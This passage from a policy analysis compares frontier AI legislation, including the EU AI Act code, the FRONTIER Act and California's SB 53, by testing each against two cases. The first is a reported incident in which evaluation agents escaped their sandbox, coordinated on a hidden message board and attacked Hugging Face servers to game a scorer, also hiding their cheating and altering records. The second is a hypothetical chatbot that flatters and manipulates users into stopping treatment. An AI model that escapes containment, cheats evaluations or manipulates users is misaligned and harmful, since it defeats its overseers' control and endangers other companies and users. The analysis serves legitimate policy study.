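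The Office can respond to a risk outside the four without new legislation, because the first step of the procedure requires signatories to take into account relevant information from the Office and its scientific panel. If the Office published a warning about accidents in power grids, every signatory would have to consider them, though each could still decide that the risk was not systemic. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission has already gone beyond the code's list, placing threats to fundamental rights beside the four in its August 2026 summary of developers' duties. Romney's office could only have reported a new danger to Congress, whereas the AI Office could act on one under its existing powers.

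### Whether the open definition leaves developers unsure

Meta makes the opposite objection, that a developer cannot know in advance what the Commission will count as systemic. The words "society as a whole" would support almost any complaint. The standard for high-impact capabilities also shifts over time, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. A model that met the test in 2026 might no longer meet it by 2028, but its developer would still have to rebut the presumption based on the amount of computation used in training.

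This uncertainty could cost a developer more than the vagueness of the FTC Act does, because the Commission can fine a developer for a first breach that is intentional or negligent, which the FTC in most cases cannot do. The code reduces the uncertainty considerably by giving developers a procedure. A developer that had followed it carefully and recorded its reasons would be hard to call negligent for missing an obscure risk. The drafters also described examples of other risks instead of leaving developers with only the definition.

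Letting an AI agent break out of a test and attack another company comes close to two of the named risks, loss of control and cyber offence. So far the main legal dispute has been about when the Act applies, not about the definition. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the incidents (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

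Both sides have some support in the Act. The exemption for research is explicit, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and much development happens before release. The people who described the planned proceedings to Bloomberg also suggested that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code supports the wider reading, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so if the Commission opens proceedings, the EU's courts may have to decide which reading is right.

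## The frontier AI bills before Congress in 2026

The main frontier AI bill in the American Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its mandate is threat-specific, with a closed list of catastrophic risks that closely resembles California's. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model's development or its use inside the company. This makes its coverage of models that are only being tested by their developers clearer than the European AI Act's, which lawyers still dispute.

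### The draft that came first

On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June, apparently a mix-up with this draft. The draft covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. It would also have written the Commerce Department's testing center into law and authorised $100 million a year for it until 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

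Most of the opposition concerned pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. For three years, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and several consumer groups objected to the pre-emption (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". LawAI considered it the best federal attempt so far, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

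In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add pre-emption of those laws to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. In July, the Science Committee approved eleven smaller bills containing most of the package. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

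### What counts as a catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk almost as California does, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of the three ways California lists: the model helps with a weapon, acts without supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or would be a listed crime if a person did it, or evades its developer's or user's control.

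The main change is in the first route, which adds cyber weapons to the CBRN ones but covers only help that is not publicly available. Adding cyber weapons partly fills a gap in California's list, which leaves out attacks that a person directs at every step. The bill excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. A developer could therefore defend itself by showing that the information is in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot provides it. The bill also excludes lawful federal government activity.

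The other conditions exclude many harms. If a model gave the same bad medical advice at a hundred hospitals and one patient died at each, the deaths would not qualify, because they would not come from a single incident or through a listed route. If automated trading by a model wiped $300 billion off share prices, the loss would not count as property damage, because the bill excludes lost equity value. Evading control is a listed route, but an escape that harms nobody is a catastrophic risk only if it makes a disaster on the required scale foreseeable.

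A closed list mainly benefits developers, who know in advance what they must test for. The FRONTIER Act does not provide a way to add to its list. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would send Congress annual summaries of reported incidents from 2028 but would not have to recommend additions to the list. Romney's 2024 bill at least required an official to study unforeseen risks and report to Congress.

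The incident-reporting rules are broader. A developer must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours if it reasonably believes that any of four things has happened: somebody has gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, a catastrophic risk has caused harm, the developer has lost control of a model, or a model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't define loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm, but the government could still act only on large events.

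### Private verifiers

The duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an annual compliance auditor |
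| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both revenue and spending conditions to move up a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on development and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework, however dangerous its models were.

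The annual auditor would check whether a company had kept its own promises, as in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act goes further by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for those promises and requiring the largest companies to have a private "independent verification organization" judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Under Secretary would license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were sound. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

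The verifier must ask whether safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or a loss of $1 billion at $10 million a life, so the model would pass easily. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, but verifiers would have to consider both the probability and the size of benefits and risks. The standard favours developers of popular products, especially since the benefits only have to be anticipated. It also assumes that enough commercial value can offset a small chance of an enormous disaster, which many members of the public would dispute.

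Private verification suits several groups. Officials would not have to hire hundreds of testers, and the bill authorises no specific sum for the work. Companies would get to choose their examiner. Organisations that promote outside assessment welcomed the bill, which would expand the market for it. Fathom called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for verifying frontier AI. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

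Verifiers have a reason to be lenient with clients they want to keep. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately safeguarded, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent. But injured people could rarely sue a verifier, since they would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The assessment duty would start only after the Under Secretary had licensed a verifier with capacity to take on clients, and companies would then have up to a year to hire one. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never start. Fatima Khan's worry that a federal testing center would lack capacity applies here too.

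Another gap is that nothing in the bill expressly obliges a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. After the verifier reports, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to them, and the verifier would then judge whether that response was adequate. The developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to reply, but apparently not for replying that it disagreed. The Under Secretary might be able to close the gap by regulation, because the bill mentions rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that phrase refers to developers or verifiers.

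### Emergency orders

If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. Romney's bill would have allowed the government only to prohibit a release.

For example, if the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary judgement, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, so the Secretary must issue a final order by then, with written findings. A final order issued on 15 April lasts 90 days, until 14 July, and the Secretary can renew it only on new findings. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it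 was arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order is issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years.

Those are strong powers over a small set of dangers, but the word "imminent" may limit them less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary act on a serious danger that exists now even if the disaster might be years away. A company would argue that Congress meant the disaster itself to be close. A court would have to choose between these readings, and its decision would matter more in practice than the wording of most entries on the list.

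The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors probably had in mind the export controls that the administration imposed in June, which forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, and which were rescinded at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under the clause, developers would get hearings and deadlines in place of sudden demands, and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. But the protection extends only as far as the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. An administration that gave another reason for restricting a model could still use any other powers it had, so developers have their own reason to want the definition to list more risks.

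### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary could by regulation raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers only the developers who present catastrophic risk, and to take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with less computation, but the Under Secretary could not lower the computing threshold in response.

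If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2024 estimate holds, a developer could match today's frontier models in two years with an eighth of the computation, and the bill would place no obligations on it. There is a reasonable case for letting the threshold rise, since ordinary models will eventually pass 10^26 operations and rules meant for the frontier would burden many harmless products. But that does not explain why the bill provides no power to lower it. The one-way rule benefits smaller developers and legislators who fear that an agency will extend its own reach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rule-making authority "narrow", evidently as a selling point.

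### Trahan's revision of November

The FRONTIER Act appeared days after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and one of the bill's sponsors cited the agents' escape in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. By August, another sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models and was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

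Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, as Targeted News Service recorded. It makes four main changes:

- An Office of AI Security would run the system under an official whom the Senate confirms. In the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary alone.
- Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents.
- The government could issue corrective orders, which would fill the gap between a verifier's advice and an emergency shutdown.
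- State laws stronger than the federal one would survive.

According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This is the only reported change that adds a new subject. The others give the government more information and more choices about the kinds of danger already listed.

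Corrective orders would make a large practical difference. Under the July bill, a Secretary who believed that a company's monitoring was poor but that no disaster was imminent could do little beyond ordering a new assessment. If the office could require a specific repair, it could deal with the problem early and would be less tempted to stretch the word "imminent". The revision does not satisfy every critic. When the July bill came out, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers had no way to report a violation. The July bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but it doesn't protect an employee who does so from dismissal.

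### Other bills and the companies' proposals

Anthropic pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress in the autumn. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on a Politico report of 16 October, the draft uses the same scale of harm as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer sources of risk. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

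This arrangement would have spared Anthropic its experience in June. It would also make the government prove its case to a judge before it could stop a model, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act binds the company before a judge rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's plan is tougher in one respect. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's June framework applies to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A developer that spent that much on research would therefore be covered even if it had no products.

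OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, has a longer list than Anthropic's draft but includes no power to block a release. Khan calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism" because it would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules.

| Proposal | Hazards covered | Strongest power | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Three listed routes to a disaster | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use | Displaces state duties on the same subjects |
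| Trahan's revision, November | Adds near misses and checks on recursive self-improvement | Adds corrective orders | Displaces only weaker laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control | A judge can suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Cyber and CBRN threats, loss of control and recursive self-improvement | Compulsory testing with published findings | Displaces state laws on the same risks |

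Each company offered to accept either a longer list or a stronger power, but not both. Two proposals are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest companies worry less about how many dangers a government body studies than about whether it can stop them.

Several members of Congress have taken other approaches. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, would build a framework on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to use the government's existing expertise in measurement. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Its bipartisan support matters because neither party can easily legislate alone in this Congress.

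Representative Tom Barrett's proposal for a cabinet-level office is the closest of these to a general-purpose mandate, because the office is meant to cover threats that the government might not see coming. Jeff Alstott asked the Senate for something similar in 2023. A seat in the cabinet would help such an office warn the President, but the office would still need its own legal powers to stop a company.

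Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and halt advanced AI development until an agency exists to oversee it. The FRONTIER Act lets companies keep working if officials are late in licensing verifiers, whereas a delay in setting up the agency would prolong the halt under the Sanders–Casar bill. That would give leading developers a strong interest in a well-staffed agency. The bill's weakness is that another part of the government would have to find and stop forbidden training runs until the agency opens.

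### Pre-emption, committees and the new majorities

The main dispute is over pre-emption. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how companies use AI, and their attorneys general could sue under the federal Act. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, backed the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the July bill drops the draft's three-year limit, so its narrower pre-emption would be permanent.

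Developers gain most from a single national rule. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor, argued that fifty different state laws would leave the country behind China (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, replied that Congress should not restrict states that are trying to keep workers safe. Under Trahan's revision, California could keep any requirement stricter than the federal one, so companies would lose much of the uniformity they wanted. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

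People rarely discuss breadth of mandate openly in this argument, but it affects the result. The sponsors tied the pre-emption mostly to the federal definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress added power grid accidents to that definition, states could no longer require reports about them. People who want strong state laws therefore have a reason to keep the definition narrow, even if they think it omits serious dangers. Preserving stronger state laws would remove that reason, because a broader federal definition would then only add protection.

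Committee jurisdiction also favours short lists. The wide June draft would have needed the attention of up to eight committees, and its drafters made progress only after splitting it by subject. A proposal for a body responsible for jobs, elections, weapons and discrimination would face the same difficulty. This is better evidence that narrow mandates have political appeal than the history of Romney's bill, though it has little to do with whether legislators agree about the dangers. Even after the split, none of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September.

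Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, beginning in January. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. A joint committee could handle a broad bill more easily than eight committees could. One precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members knew the subject well and wanted the industry to grow.

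Other members have begun to prepare for the next Congress. In November, Beyer, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. The caucus has no power over companies, but it plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI failures for Congress as they happen. Members could then hear about an unlisted danger without waiting for an agency to report it.

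Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the new Senate, the 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which on the present count means at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

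## Two failures tested against each mandate

The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws cover only disasters that happen in one of the ways they list. Supporters of a general-purpose mandate object that nobody can write an adequate list for a technology whose abilities surprise its builders. This objection is easier to judge against two particular failures. The first is real and happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The second is a hypothetical chatbot that slowly manipulates its users without ever causing a dramatic event.

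### The argument against a closed list

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) calls this the unexpected capabilities problem. Developers train a frontier model on a great deal of data and then run tests to find out what it can do. The tests may miss some dangerous abilities, and others may appear only after release, when users find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to other software. A legislature that writes its list beforehand is therefore guessing. The Senate committee that refused to list unfair business practices in 1914 had a similar worry about human inventiveness.

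The argument works better against some lists than others. A law can list harms, such as cyberattacks, or the means a model might use to cause them, and the means change much faster. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart pooled their work, a danger no law had listed. But they used that work to break into another company's servers, and most lists of AI threats include cyberattacks.

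An open mandate also gives legislators no way to judge whether the body is succeeding. Suppose an office must test every frontier model for five listed risks, and developers release twelve models in a year. The office must run 60 tests, so if it runs 48, a legislative committee can see that a fifth of the work is missing. A duty to address "risks from frontier AI" doesn't require any countable number of tests. The best reply is that an office could run all 60 tests and still miss the failure that matters. A general-purpose body could also announce its priorities each year and let legislators hold it to them.

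A broad mandate doesn't give an oversight body the means to detect a failure either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI had the models, the logs and the staff, and a government body with unlimited jurisdiction but none of those would probably have noticed even later, unless someone had a duty to tell it.

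### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks required an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI tested the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do without those limits. It intended the agents to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with each other.

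OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had already got around both restrictions during training. In May they began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the message board existed or why it mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the board. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by 8 July agents had built another board.

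About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July.

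The agents apparently joined the attack to cheat on the test. Their most common reason was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Most already had correct answers obtained by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they feared, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents also rarely gave up on a task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

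Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from the week of the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation from their review. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew in May.

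### What each body could have done about the attack

The table shows how each plan would have applied if it had been law in July 2026, with staff in place, and the models had been above its computing threshold. The British institute and the European regime are shown as they existed then. The answers are interpretations of the texts, and a court could disagree with several of them.

| Body or plan | Was the hazard covered? | Could it act during internal tests? | Would it have been told? | What could it order? |
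|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes, there is no list | Unclear | Probably, through required incident reporting | Audits; no stated power to stop a test |
| S. 5616 | Yes, as a cyber risk | Only by setting standards | No duty to report incidents | Fines for breaking its standards |
| SB 53, California | Yes in kind, but probably not in scale | Only by receiving reports | Probably not | Nothing, though the attorney general can seek fines |
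| British institute | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only if OpenAI chose | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, under two named risks | Disputed | Within five days, if the code's promise applies | Nothing until 2 August; then restrictions and fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes in kind, but orders require a catastrophic risk | Yes | Within 72 hours | Suspension, if the risk is imminent |

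The U.S. Senate bill of 2024, S. 5616, named the right hazard but would have been of little use. Its office could have forbidden a release outside the company, but the model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The bill also covered only models accessible to American users. Even if a court had read this to include models awaiting release, it would have had less reason to include one that only a company's staff would ever use.

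If the model had been covered, the office could have set standards for reducing cyber risks during development, perhaps including better isolation of agents under test, and fined OpenAI for ignoring them. But developers had to report only on how they applied the standards, so the office might have learned of the attack from the news.

California's law covers a company's internal use of its models, and its list includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in the law's reporting clause, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports.

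Only one part of the clause could apply without a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions of that part in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of them uncertain. They could not tell from the public record whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August reports partly answered this question. Agents tried to disguise their cheating and alter records of their actions, but Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A prosecutor could argue that the automated scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI could answer that fooling a grading program is not deceiving the company.

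The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. They object that officials need a report to find out whether an incident reveals a greater risk, yet the developer has to send one only if it does.

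California also gets information from large developers, which must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. However, an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that must report its assessments, but has no minimum standard for making them, has a reason to assess less. The state also could not have ordered OpenAI to change anything. The California Legislature conceded in the findings of its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

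Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right about some of its duties. From 2026, an outside auditor would have examined OpenAI every year and might have noticed how weakly the company isolated its agents. But the bill's ban on unreasonably risky uses exempted training and evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when the attack happened.

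In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the independence and registration of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither, as described there, adds a hazard to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes an amendment OpenAI has asked for, which would require developers to monitor "frontier models under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would extend the law to the stage at which this attack happened and would not require mass casualties, but it is written narrowly to address the failure that has just occurred.

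The FRONTIER Act does better, because a developer must report a loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a report would have been due by 23 July, two days after it told the public. The duty might have arisen earlier, because the 72 hours start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the team's observations in late May met that standard, the government would have had a report by early June, more than five weeks before the attack. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI could argue that a few notes and some forbidden internet use did not amount to it. It could also argue that one team's knowledge was not the company's.

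An early report would not have given the Secretary of Commerce much power. The U.S. House text allows an emergency order only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and agents leaving each other notes would hardly have shown that in June. The case for an order was stronger by 20 July, since the agents had also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI was by then stopping the tests and locking away the model's weights itself, but an order could still have set the terms for restarting. The Secretary may make specified safeguards a condition of using a model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs.

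In Europe, the code clearly covered the hazard, because the attack resembled two of its four named risks. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on these models until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, and lawyers still dispute whether those rules apply to a model that was never on the market.

Under an open mandate, the attack would have fallen within the remit of both the British institute and the Blumenthal–Hawley body. The institute could have studied it but needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence. OpenAI told reporters that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it did so voluntarily. The senators' outline did not state whether a licence covered testing or whether the body could revoke one. The best evidence for open mandates comes from older laws. The FTC and California's attorney general both used general bans on unfair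 practices to pursue OpenAI. They did not have to check whether the attack was on a list of threats, but they could act only after it had happened.

### Manipulation without a single incident

Suppose that 50 million people regularly use a chatbot whose developer trains it to earn high satisfaction ratings. The chatbot learns to flatter people, feed their doubts about other sources of advice and encourage them to rely on it instead, because this raises its ratings. Nobody at the company intended this. Over a year, one user in 100,000 stops taking a necessary medicine after months of such conversations and dies.

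That makes 500 deaths, ten times the number in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. But each death follows a different set of conversations, and each doctor sees one patient who gave up treatment. If one user in a hundred would have died that year anyway, the chatbot raises the total from 500,000 to 500,500, a 0.1 percent increase that no one would find without looking for it. The FDA had similar trouble with Banbar, whose victims died of a disease they already had.

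| Body or plan | Is the hazard covered? | Could it act after release? | Would it be told? | What could it order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes, there is no list | Probably | Only if the developer noticed | Audits; users could also sue |
| S. 5616 | No | No | No | Nothing, though it could study the risk |
| SB 53, California | No | No | No | Nothing |
| British institute | Yes | It could test the public model | Only if the developer chose | Nothing |
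| EU AI Act and code | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Yes | In the developer's risk report, if its tests found the habit | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal, and fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | No | No | Nothing |

The FRONTIER Act excludes this case on two grounds. First, the casualties must come from "a single incident", which the bill doesn't define. A court might accept that the release of the faulty version was one incident with 500 victims. Second, the model must have done one of the things the bill lists. It did not help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and manipulation is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. The only other act listed is evading the control of the developer or a user. Applying that here would be a strained reading, because a person misled by a chatbot can still close the window.

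The bill's reporting rules would not help either. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer, but not one that deceives customers. The private verifiers judge only safeguards against catastrophic risk, so a verifier who noticed the behavior would have no clear duty to report it. States could probably still legislate on the problem, since the bill overrides their laws only on matters connected with catastrophe. California's current law has the same two obstacles as the bill.

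Under S. 5616, the office could have studied manipulation for Congress, but it would have had no right to see the company's conversations with users. Even if manipulation had been on its list, the office would have had no clear power to recall a model already on sale.

The British institute could test the chatbot as any customer can, and its founding priorities included effects on society. Such tests might show that the model flatters people and discourages them from seeing a doctor, but they would not show how often this happens to real users or what those users do next, because the company holds that information.

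European law handles the case best. The code names harmful manipulation, so a developer that follows it must test for the problem and report to the AI Office. This partly answers the complaint that a mandate doesn't detect anything, because somebody has to look for a listed hazard, whereas an open definition relies on the developer to think of it. The company could argue that its model did not distort beliefs "strategically", since the habit was a by-product of training. If that argument succeeded, the Act's general definition would still cover serious harm to public health, though the company could reply that weaker chatbots flatter people too, so the risk is not specific to the most capable models.

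There is a reasonable case for leaving manipulation off a list of catastrophes. Helpful persuasion also changes beliefs, as when a chatbot convinces a frightened patient to keep taking a medicine. A regulator that polices manipulation may therefore end up deciding which beliefs to protect, which was one objection to the FTC's proposed policy on chatbots' answers. The regulator could partly avoid this by judging a model's methods, such as whether it hides its aims or exploits a user's distress, instead of the opinions it encourages. Diffuse harms also need different powers. An order that takes effect at once makes sense when a model is attacking other computers, but a slow rise in deaths leaves time for evidence and a hearing. The sponsors of a narrow bill could fairly want another agency to handle diffuse harms.

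### Which gaps the lists cause

Changing one part of a mandate at a time can show what causes a gap. Adding loss of control to S. 5616's list would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because the bill's office could still only have blocked a release. Extending the office's powers to models in internal use would have helped, even with the same list. In the FRONTIER Act, a power to order repairs without an imminent catastrophe would have let officials respond to an early report. Trahan's revision adds such a power without changing the listed routes to a disaster.

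| Body or plan | Main gap in the Hugging Face attack | Main gap in the manipulation case |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Timing and powers, both unstated | Powers and detection |
| S. 5616 | Trigger and timing | List |
| SB 53, California | Scale of harm, and powers | List, single-incident rule and powers |
| British institute | Powers | Powers |
| EU AI Act and code | Timing | Detection |
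| FRONTIER Act, July text | Condition on the emergency power | List and single-incident rule |

None of the gaps in the attack case came from a missing entry on a list. The closest is the scale of harm that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include in their definitions of a hazard. The lists do matter in the manipulation case. To cover it, legislators would have to add manipulation to the routes listed in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act and also delete the single-incident rule, which would probably exclude the 500 deaths on its own.

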